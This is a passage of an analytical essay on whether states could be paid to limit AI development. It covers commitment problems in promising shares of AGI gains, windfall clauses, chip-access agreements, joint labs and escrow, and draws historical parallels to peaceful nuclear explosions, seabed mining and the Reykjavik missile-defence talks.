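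Other governments have also presented limits on AI as a question of fairness. India has argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap between countries, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. The signatories included Canada and the United Arab Emirates, both home to companies that have tried to reach the frontier. Neither country appears to rule out outside inspection, although neither has as much to give up as the United States or China.

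American officials who call for AI dominance usually give practical reasons for it. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain American AI dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Someone who wants dominance for these reasons can in principle accept another way of achieving the same goals. The administration is less flexible about outside authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

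Washington has also put a price on part of its lead. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue, and that December he approved H200 sales in return for a 25% cut. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, complained that the first deal made national security principles look negotiable for a fee, which is the kind of objection Tetlock describes. Some American politicians therefore think the lead should not be sold, but the president does not seem to agree.

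Many other countries want "sovereign AI", meaning systems and data centres under their own control. Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for sovereign computing power in 2024, and South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build a national model. Most such projects run on American chips, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that year. These governments are buying a degree of independence, so a seller of chips could offer that independence as payment for restraint. A subscription to a foreign company's model would be worth less to them because it would increase the dependence they are trying to escape.

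There is little survey evidence on whether citizens hold AI sacred. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. This suggests that most don't see the American lead in AI as beyond compromise, but the question concerned domestic rules, not an agreement with China. A better test would ask Americans and Chinese a version of the Iranian survey's question, whether their country should stop building more advanced AI if the benefits were great enough. No one seems to have published such a survey.

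### How to word an offer

If some of the people who matter do hold AI sacred, the form and wording of an offer may matter more than its size. "Accept $500 billion and stop" would be a taboo trade-off, and so would an invitation to give up competing in exchange for the benefits of AI, which is close to what Amodei proposed in 2024. Atran and Axelrod write in *Reframing Sacred Values* that people can take a material offer on a sacred issue as an insult. Threats, including trade restrictions, may work no better, since sanctions angered people in the Iranian survey about as much as money did.

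Under a mutual limit, both sides give up the same thing, so neither government has to say that it sold anything. The symbolic concessions in the 2007 study worked this way. For AI, the American concession might be a public statement that China has an equal right to develop the technology, followed by identical limits on both countries. The statement would cost little money, but Washington may dislike acknowledging that equal right, which is what Beijing would value.

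Negotiators could also present the choice as a tragic one, between national independence and the survival of the people it is meant to protect. Both governments already say that humans must remain in control of AI, so a limit on systems that might escape human control would serve a value that each has endorsed. This framing will persuade only people who believe the danger is real. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a decision easier because it rules out comparison. A government that sees only one sacred value at stake may therefore refuse quickly.

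Money could still matter, because governments that don't treat AI as sacred will want compensation, as will the companies and workers hurt by a limit. The Iranian results suggest keeping the money out of the agreement that limits AI. A separate trade or energy deal could provide it, perhaps some months later. The payment might still seem insulting if domestic opponents connected the two deals. A government that doubted the second deal would ever come would also want it signed first.

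## Whether a promised share would be paid

A state that gives up its AI programme for a share of the gains has to stop before it collects that share. By then its partner may have AGI, and the state that stopped may have nothing left to bargain with. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

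Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), uses two gunslingers to illustrate the problem. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead man can't punish a betrayal. States also have no authority above them to enforce promises, and a state that has fallen hopelessly behind in AI may be just as unable to punish a broken one.

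### A promise of 20%

Rivals can avoid a costly fight by dividing what they want roughly in proportion to their strength, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Suppose two states expect AGI to yield 1,000 units, and the weaker one has a 20% chance of winning the race. The stronger state offers 200 units, and the weaker one accepts and stops racing.

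The stronger state then builds AGI. It can pay 200 units and keep 800, or keep all 1,000 and accept whatever harm the other state can do in return. It has a material reason to pay only if that harm would cost it at least 200 units, so the promise is worth nothing if the weaker state can do no harm. A weaker state that foresees this will race instead of signing, even though both states would have preferred a deal that was kept.

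How much harm the weaker state can do depends on the balance of power after AGI. Suppose that a refusal to pay leads to a conflict, that the winner takes everything, and that the fighting destroys a tenth of the gains. The reasoning in Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then gives the range of shares that both states would prefer to fighting:

| Leader's chance of winning the conflict | Smallest share the other state would accept | Largest share the leader would pay |
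|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 37% |
| 80% | 18% | 28% |
| 90% | 9% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning expects to keep 81% by fighting, so it won't pay more than 19%. The promised 20% is safe if the leader's chance is at most 78%, because the other state would fight rather than accept less. Between 78% and 89%, the leader would still pay 20% to avoid a fight, but it could probably force the other state to accept less. Above 89%, it would rather fight than pay 20%. If it is certain to win and would lose nothing in the conflict, it will pay nothing.

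Powell also gives a general condition, under which such deals fail when the shift in power is larger than what the two states save by not fighting. The weaker state can use its power while it still has some, or accept a promise that its partner will keep only as far as the later balance of power requires. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, and fighting destroys a tenth of the gains, the deal fails when the leader's chance of winning jumps by more than about 11 percentage points. If fighting destroys 30%, the limit is about 43 points.

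None of this requires bad faith or suspicion. In Fearon's model both governments understand each other's motives perfectly, and the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. He thinks Russia might have liked to promise in 1914 not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, so that Germany and Austria would not attack before Russia grew stronger. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise, so it was not worth making. (Mikhail Gorbachev had similar doubts in 1986 about Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences.)

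### How much doubt a share can survive

Governments sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, and a small share makes this easier. In the earlier example, a government with logarithmic utility wanted only 0.30% of the prize. A winner that owed this share would keep 99.7%, so it would gain very little by defaulting, and a slight concern for its reputation might be enough to make it pay. Security would be a stronger motive to default, since the money could help a former rival catch up.

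Doubt about payment still raises the share the state would demand. The table shows the smallest share the same state would accept, assuming it has a wealth of 1 and a 20% chance of winning 1,000, and that a broken promise would leave it with 1.

| Chance that the winner pays | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.30% | 0.025% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 30% | 67% | 9.9% | 0.20% |
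| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With any of the three utility functions, no share is enough once the chance of payment falls below the state's own chance of winning. A state with a 2% chance of winning can tolerate far more doubt about payment than a state with a 50% chance, so promised shares suit a distant follower better than a close rival.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

One way to make payment more likely is to give the seller some power over the winner. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient largely unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Money and monitored access to a model are normally benefits. Unmonitored access to the most capable models, offensive military technology and a say in how a state uses its AI are forms of power. The boundary is blurred because a very large investment that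 the giver can't take back also makes the recipient stronger.

The post argues that the United States might have to share power to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. If the United States offered only benefits, China might worry that it would break the agreement, keep sole control of the technology and leave China with little. A deal can fail if the other state believes the leader could default without serious consequences, even if that belief is false.

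The conflict model gives a rough estimate of how much power the seller needs to secure its share. If fighting destroys a tenth of the gains, the seller needs about a 22% chance of winning to be sure of its 20%. Alternatively, if the seller could destroy a fifth of the gains, even a leader certain to win would do as well by paying the 20% as by fighting. But a state that is certain to lose has little reason to start a war, so a veto would be more believable than a threat of war. For example, the two states could design a data centre that runs only while both authorise it.

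Fearon finds a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. But a leader gives up much more by sharing power than by sharing money. A state with copies of the best models can use them to restart its own programme, and a leader that follows Amodei's recommendation to make its lead as large as possible will not want to hand them over.

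### Contracts with companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for committing AI developers in advance to share their gains. It proposes that companies sign legally binding pledges to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

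Under this schedule, a company would give away a fifth of its profits only once they reached nearly 11% of world output, or about $12 trillion at 2024 levels. The money would go to projects that benefit humanity broadly, so a state that had stopped its own programme would have no special claim to it.

Signing the pledge has a low expected cost while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion would face an expected present cost of about $650 million. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the clause would influence companies' decisions only once they thought transformative AI was plausible. Companies would therefore have the strongest motive to escape the pledge just as it began to affect their decisions.

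Courts would enforce the pledge, and recipients would get nothing until the windfall arrived. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close many loopholes, but they say the pledge probably can't by itself stop a company that deliberately breaks it. Courts also have no power over a government that changes the law or takes over the company. If the lead became overwhelming, recipients would depend on the goodwill of the company's home country.

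### Access to chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement among states, modelled loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use measures such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undermining the agreement. They would check one another's compliance, with inspections by an international body, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

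Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training and cash, without having to wait for a future dividend. O'Keefe wants these benefits to be generous, but designed so that a recipient can't leave the agreement and keep the chips and models. That design protects the giver, but a state selling its restraint needs protection in case the giver breaks its promise.

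The United States would be the hardest member to punish, though at present its allies could do so. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could refuse to supply the United States if it stopped sharing. The threat would weaken if the United States already had enough chips, and disappear if its AI could replace the foreign suppliers.

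Access can also change when a new government takes office. The Biden administration published a rule in its final days that sorted countries into three groups with different access to American chips. A week before the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it.

### Jointly owned projects

A promised share is safer if the recipient owns part of the system that produces the gains. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give countries access to cutting-edge systems. They tentatively suggest that joint development or access could persuade states to accept international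 rules.

The partners would have to enforce a joint project themselves, and each would benefit as soon as the system worked. No partner would be far ahead unless it seized the project, so the project's location matters a lot. If all the computers were in one country, that country could take them over. If each partner held a complete copy of the model, neither could shut the other out, but either could use its copy to start racing again from the same point.

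A state with a 20% chance of winning alone should welcome a new race from equal positions, which might give it an even chance. The leader would be worse off because its own chance would fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project led by the United States with its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase. This would be easier for Washington to accept, but it would offer China no share before that phase.

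### Instalments and deposits

The two sides could also divide the bargain into small steps, with payment in instalments, so that neither has to trust the other very far. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling its programme, and restart if the United States broke the agreement. The threat to restart would enforce the deal only while a restarted programme could still catch up or do some damage. Once the buyer's lead became overwhelming, it could stop paying, but the seller would keep the instalments it had already received.

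The same post mentions escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a state's valuable assets and keeps them from the state if it breaks its promise. The agreement could give the forfeited assets to the seller. But a state can deposit only what it already owns, so escrow in effect turns the share back into a fixed payment. In the earlier example, a leader as rich as the seller could cover the 0.25 units that a government with γ = 2 wanted, but not the 2.98 that one with logarithmic utility wanted.

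The deposit would also have to be somewhere the winner couldn't reach. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held in Europe. A state with a decisive advantage might seize a deposit or coerce the custodian. It might also just give up the deposit, since the loss would be small next to its gains from AGI.

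### A matchmaker that pays for itself

All of these schemes need someone to enforce or fund them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes one that would rely on neither government coercion nor public money. A Pigouvian charge, such as a carbon tax, makes people pay for the harm their actions do to others. Kapelko's matchmaker would help AI laboratories find partners with whom to share computing power, data and ideas. It would charge a fee on each deal equal to the extra expected damage from faster progress, and spend the money on AI safety research.

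The model assumes a race in which the first laboratory to deploy its AI takes most of the value. Suppose deployment costs 1 unit, a disaster would cost each laboratory 10, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the follower gets 20% of the value. The laboratories will rush to deploy once the prize is worth 1.85 units, although deployment is worth the risk only above 2.78. Kapelko calls this range the "Suicide Region", a term from earlier work by Tan. It disappears if safety research raises the chance of safe AI to about 97%. It also disappears if the follower's share rises to a third, but Kapelko points out that someone with the power to coerce the winner would have to enforce that share.

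The matchmaker would punish cheats by excluding them from later deals. Suppose a deal is worth 5 units to each of two laboratories, and each pays 2 units of the fee. A laboratory that makes the deal in private saves 2 units but gives up a gain of 3 units on every later deal. If there is one deal a year and the laboratory values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, those later deals are worth 27 units to it, so it should pay the fee. If it expects to need partners so little that it values next year's gains at less than 40% of this year's, it should cheat.

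A laboratory close to a decisive lead would be in that position. Kapelko says the matchmaker must start before capabilities advance far, and acknowledges that governments and others with vast resources could bypass it. The fees would also have to fund safety research that didn't make AI more capable. Even if all this worked, a state that held back would get safer AI but no payment, because the money would go to researchers.

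### Paying while the lead is still growing

Supporters of shares can reply that power may not shift all at once. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. As long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight. If AI progress is gradual, governments could similarly renegotiate every year and base each payment on the power the seller still has.

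The payments might have to be large. Suppose AI brings the same gains every year, governments value every unit equally, and next year's gains are worth 97% of this year's. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a tenth of the gains. If that chance never changed, paying the other state 18% of the gains each year would be enough to prevent a conflict. If it rises by one point a year, the leader has to pay about 47% this year, because the other state has a better chance of winning now than it will have later. If it rises by two points a year, the leader has to pay 76%, and if it rises by three, more than the whole year's gains.

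These figures assume that the leader will pay as little as it can get away with in later years, whereas the earlier limit of 11 points assumed that it would pay as much as it could without preferring to fight. Rapid growth makes instalments harder, because most of the gains are still to come. If AI's gains grow by just 2% a year, a one-point shift requires slightly more than all of this year's gains. A government that values extra wealth less as it gets richer would accept a smaller payment. For other governments, yearly payments work worst in the fast-growing world that racers expect.

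The reply is stronger if the payment is access to AI instead of a dividend. A state that receives 10 units of benefit a year and loses access after eight years has had 80 units, while a state promised a dividend in the tenth year has received nothing by then. The recipient also keeps the medicines, trained workers and new factories it gained. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support foreign access to AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power.

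If the seller gets access through a company's servers, the buyer has a way to respond if the seller secretly resumes its programme, because the company can cut off that access at any time. The seller needs a matching threat, such as a halted programme that it can restart or a supply of chips that the buyer depends on. CNAS would share benefits but little power, since it wants data-centre partnerships in the Gulf to include safeguards that keep those countries from overtaking the American lead in computing power.

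Current access can't completely replace a share, because it gives the seller only the value of the AI that exists now, and the racers' largest claims are about later systems. A government with γ = 2 might settle for several good years of access, because it wants only a quarter of its present wealth, but one that wants a fifth of a thousandfold gain would still be owed almost all of that fifth when the lead became decisive.

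## How past negotiations treated extreme claims about new technology

Governments have bargained before over technologies whose promoters expected enormous gains. Three well-documented cases are nuclear explosives for digging canals, mining metals from the ocean floor, and a shield against nuclear missiles. In each, one side tried to win agreement by promising to share benefits that did not yet exist, as a buyer of restraint might do with AGI.

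### Nuclear explosions for peaceful use

In the late 1950s Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and his colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory proposed using nuclear explosions to dredge ports, dig canals and extract natural resources. The US Atomic Energy Commission took up the idea as Project Plowshare. *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics* (Barletta, 2001) quotes a 1968 textbook in which Teller and three co-writers called radioactivity "the least of the problems" in blasting a new canal. They also suggested irrigating selected crops with water from reservoirs dug by nuclear explosions, although the water would contain radioactive tritium.

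The idea looked cheap because a large bomb costs little more than a small one. In 1964 the commission expected to charge $350,000 for an explosion equal to 10,000 tons of TNT, or $35 a ton, and $600,000 for one equal to 2 million tons, or 30 cents a ton.

The laboratories also wanted to prevent an international ban on nuclear testing, and useful explosions gave them a reason to keep testing. Barletta reports that officials at the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department feared that other countries would use the idea as a pretext for building bombs, but Plowshare's supporters often overruled them.

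Extreme claims about peaceful nuclear explosions became part of a bargain over restraint in the 1960s, when governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to make them or any other nuclear explosive. According to *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024), these states worried about missing an important technology and insisted on guaranteed access to it. The treaty therefore promised them something close to a share in the technology's success. Article V committed the parties to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to them without discrimination, and to charge as little as possible for the devices, excluding the cost of research.

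Brazil and India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives themselves. Barletta finds that agencies and factions in Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa used the idea of peaceful explosives to argue for developing what was in effect an atomic weapon. People who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one could work on the same project because each group could see a different purpose in it. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Cheap access to another country's explosives could not give the people who wanted a bomb what they hoped to gain.

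Peaceful nuclear explosions were a disappointment. The United States carried out 27 tests under its Plowshare program. Some released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and no company sold it to the public. In 1970 an American commission on a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific concluded that nobody had yet shown nuclear excavation to be feasible. The 1963 test ban was another obstacle. As Corden (2024) points out in a letter also titled *More on nuclear treaties*, the ban prohibited even underground explosions if they spread radioactive debris across a border. Plowshare ended in 1975. Soviet engineers set off more than 120 peaceful explosions and had some success in putting out burning gas wells and creating underground storage caverns.

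No state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil and Argentina gave up the option of such explosions in the early 1990s, and Brazil joined the treaty in 1998. China tried to keep an exemption for peaceful explosions in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until June 1996, a few months before it opened for signature. The test ban will cover peaceful explosions if it ever enters into force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of the test ban, which left Article V with almost no practical effect.

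### Metals on the ocean floor

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged the General Assembly to place the deep seabed under international control for the benefit of all humanity. Much of the excitement was about manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps several kilometres down that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Using estimates by the mining engineer John Mero, Pardo said that the Pacific nodules held 14.7 billion tons of nickel, enough for 150,000 years. He expected a seabed agency to have at least $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries by 1975, partly from oil and gas. Rich countries then gave about $6.5 billion a year in aid.

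Pardo acknowledged that his request had aroused "astonishment, if not suspicion", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Few delegates disputed that the seabed held wealth. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, told the General Assembly that the prospect of "mineral wealth" must not start a new competition among marine nations. According to UN records, another delegate noted a year after Pardo's speech that a UN committee's report had shown how inadequate information about the seabed was. Governments nevertheless spent most of the next fourteen years negotiating how to divide the wealth.

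Some delegates thought the seabed talks concerned more than metal. Engo (1977), in *Statement made by Mr. P. B. Engo, Chairman of the First Committee*, spoke of creating a new "legal and economic order" for the oceans. His committee was responsible for the seabed rules, which became Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention.

Under Part XI, a new International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the income. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant would mine the other. This is like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose a slice, and it works even if the Authority knows little about the sites' value.

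Miners would also pay a share of their profits, which would rise as they became more profitable. Suppose a company had spent $1 billion on a mine, had recovered its costs and was now making $300 million a year from the mining itself. If it chose to pay partly from profits, it would owe 40% of the first $100 million, 50% of the second and 70% of the third. That comes to $160 million, plus a charge of 4% of the value of the metal.

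Negotiators tried to test the claims. In the late 1970s a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of a seabed mine, which delegates from both rich and poor countries used to judge what payments a mine could afford. The model could show that a charge was too high for a given price of nickel, but nobody could know what nickel would cost in twenty years. Some of the other evidence was false. In 1974 the CIA used nodule mining as a cover story for the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and the story made the industry look more advanced than it was.

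President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He accepted most of it but objected to the deep seabed mining rules in Part XI, including limits on production, compulsory sales of technology and the power of other states to amend the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign.

Meanwhile, metal prices had stayed too low to make seabed mining attractive. By 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect the following year, but hardly any of them were rich. Governments then negotiated a separate agreement that replaced the parts of the deal to which industrial countries objected:

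| | Part XI in 1982 | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states help pay for its first mine | It begins with joint ventures, and states need not pay for a mine |
| Technology | Miners may have to sell theirs to the Enterprise | No compulsory sales |
| Production | Annual limits, to protect mines on land | No such limits |
| Payments by miners | Detailed schedule of charges and profit shares | Rates to be set later, similar to those for mining on land |
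| Decisions by the Authority's council | Large majorities on important questions | Three of the four major consumers of the metals can also block a decision |

The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The United States signed it, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

Odunton (2012), the head of the International Seabed Authority, reported that it had adopted rules for prospecting and exploring for two types of mineral deposit. By the end of 2025 nobody had begun mining the nodules commercially. Demand for battery metals has revived interest in them, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law, without going through the Authority. The nickel Pardo described exists, so he may yet be right about the metal, but his forecast of income for poor countries was at least half a century too early.

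### Missile defence at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". At the time of the 1986 Reykjavik summit, the main idea was to put hundreds of lasers in orbit to burn holes in Soviet rockets as they rose, according to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017). Soviet leaders feared that the United States could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and use the shield to stop the rest. A shield that worked that well would have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

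Soviet experts doubted that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would work. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*. The Soviet government still approved two large research programmes in July 1985, so that by 1995 it would have the technology for a similar defence if it needed one. Podvig's documents suggest that Soviet defence companies were promoting their own projects, many of them older than SDI. A government can therefore doubt a claim and still spend heavily in case it is true, especially if its own industry profits.

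On the first afternoon of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence if both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev replied that he "could not take the President seriously". The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, so sharing its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the missile defence project if he thought the benefits would not be shared.

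The next morning Reagan added that sharing was in America's own interest, because a defence that everybody had would threaten nobody (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986). This answered the commitment problem better than his personal assurance, since it gave later presidents a motive to keep the promise, but only if they agreed that a shared defence was safer than an American monopoly. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust" (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Reykjavik File*, 2006).

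Gorbachev offered disarmament in exchange for restraint. In the last session, he proposed that both countries scrap all their strategic nuclear arms by the end of 1996. In return, neither would withdraw for ten years from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences, and both would keep their work on space-based defences in the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but wanted to continue all the testing that the treaty allowed and to be free to deploy defences afterwards. The two governments disagreed about which tests the treaty allowed. Gorbachev said he saw no need to "sign on blindly to SDI", according to the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986). The summit ended without an agreement.

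If Velikhov's commission was right, the restriction would have expired several years before anyone could build a prototype. Reagan turned down an offer to eliminate the strategic arsenal he feared most to avoid a limit that might barely have constrained him. Gorbachev gave up the same agreement over a weapon his own experts expected to fail. Reagan valued the shield highly, comparing it to the gas masks armies kept after banning poison gas, and he had promised the American public not to give it up. His military chiefs might have rejected the bargain anyway, since they estimated that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional forces.

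Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share the missile shield. They think the American government would have come under pressure to deliver, with the public in favour and most of the military and foreign-policy establishment opposed. A state that doubts such a promise can still accept it if it gives up nothing in return, but Gorbachev would have had to agree to the shield in exchange.

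The Soviet leadership changed its position within five months. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and by then a leading dissident, told a scientists' forum in Moscow that SDI would never be militarily significant and that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on it. Two weeks later the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, agreed to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. On 28 February a Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart about the decision, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987).

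Von Hippel, who helped to organise the forum, acknowledges that Sakharov was not the only influence. Velikhov's group had already convinced Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI for a tenth of what it cost the United States. Another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, supported the concession, arguing mainly that it would appeal to European and American public opinion. Politburo minutes published by the National Security Archive also show Gorbachev discussing which step would most impress the outside world. He therefore had a political reason to make the concession when he did, as well as expert advice that made it look safe.

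In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) never produced the shield Reagan had described. By 2017 the United States had 30 long-range interceptors on land and others on ships, and was spending about $10 billion a year on missile defence. Some restraint also came without any Soviet payment. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had warned Reagan that Congress would cut SDI's budget deeply if he reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. In 2025 Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit with the Golden Dome project.

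### What changed negotiators' minds

Arguments against extreme claims worked fastest in the case of missile defence. Four years after Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the Soviet government stopped treating it as an obstacle to a missile treaty, although no one had built the system. Physicists could compare the cost of a space laser with the cost of extra warheads and decoys before the laser existed. Some of the same analysis applies to claims that superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence. Fearon, for example, lists ways to protect a nuclear force. The analogy is limited because nobody knows what a superintelligence would invent, whereas Velikhov's group knew what kind of weapon it had to defeat.

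Experiments did more to lower expectations of peaceful nuclear explosions. They broke rock and moved earth, as Teller had predicted, but the gas they produced was radioactive and nobody would buy it. It took almost two decades of tests to settle the matter in the United States, and the evidence had less effect on governments or officials who wanted the explosives for another reason.

Negotiators on seabed mining largely waited. The 1994 agreement came 27 years after Pardo's speech, and the evidence that mattered most was that no mining industry had developed. Low metal prices were not the only cause, since the end of the Cold War and the spread of free-market policies also made poorer countries more willing to rewrite Part XI.

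In both the nuclear and seabed cases, the promoters were right about the physical facts and wrong about the cost. A government weighing claims about AGI should likewise ask for separate evidence that a system can do the work and that using it on a large scale will be profitable, because the evidence may be good for one claim and poor for the other.

### Whether promised shares helped

Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions probably made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept. The nuclear powers gave up little, since they would keep control of the devices and recipients would pay for them. The promise did not win over Brazil and India, which wanted to be able to make the devices themselves. Similarly, a promise to share AGI's economic benefits could satisfy governments that want growth but not those that want to be able to build AGI themselves.

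Negotiating over shares made the seabed agreement harder to reach. In the earlier calculations, governments with logarithmic utility could divide a large prize more easily than a small one, but in the seabed talks the expectation of a vast prize led to years of argument over percentages, ownership and votes. The parties agreed more easily once the prize had shrunk and the 1994 agreement had postponed setting rates. They could safely postpone this because no state was about to gain control of the seabed and dictate the terms. If one country were about to build AGI, the others would have good reason to settle the shares before it did.

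At Reykjavik, Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology did not help because Gorbachev did not believe it. He judged the promise by American behaviour on ordinary trade. By that standard, a government that restricts sales of advanced chips will find it hard to persuade China that it will later share AGI. Selling some of those chips first, or sharing useful AI applications, would be better evidence than another promise.

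### A technology that beat its forecasts

These three disappointments are a biased sample, so they can't show how often extreme claims about new technology come true. Governments negotiate for years over technologies that are slow to arrive, and historians remember the failures partly because the claims were extravagant. When a technology succeeds quickly, companies often build it before diplomats have time to divide its benefits.

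Computing is a counterexample. In 1953 IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders that the company had expected five orders for its first commercial scientific computer and had received 18. At a rent of about $15,000 a month each, those orders were worth $3.2 million a year. If another country had offered the United States ten times that sum every year to stay out of computing, the offer would have seemed generous. Yet even adjusted for inflation, it is less than a thousandth of the roughly $630 billion the world spent on semiconductors in 2024. The United States would have had a strong reason to break the deal.

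Even the optimists did not see how far chip technology would go. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made what seemed a bold prediction that a chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975, and he was cautious about extrapolating much further. The largest chips now hold more than 100 billion. The earlier method for discounting claims, which averages a forecast with experience of older industries, would have made Moore's good forecast less accurate.

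A share of the gains would have worked better than a fixed payment both when a technology was overestimated and when it was underestimated. The nuclear powers lost almost nothing by promising to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which never became useful, while a country that gave up computing for a tenth of the industry's income would have grown rich as the industry grew. This is a strong argument for paying in shares, provided that the seller can collect them.

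Computing also differed early on from the technologies that disappointed, because customers bought more than sellers expected and costs kept falling. AI resembles computing more than seabed mining in this respect, since the price of using a model of a given capability has also fallen steeply. This supports large forecasts of economic gain. It is much weaker evidence for a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on how rivals can respond, as it did with missile defence.

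## Whether the risk of a shared catastrophe lowers the price

A government that overestimated the value of seabed nickel or orbiting lasers risked wasting its money. Superintelligence may be far more dangerous, because its makers could lose control of it and destroy themselves along with their rivals. If stopping would remove a danger to the state itself, the state should accept a smaller payment to stop.

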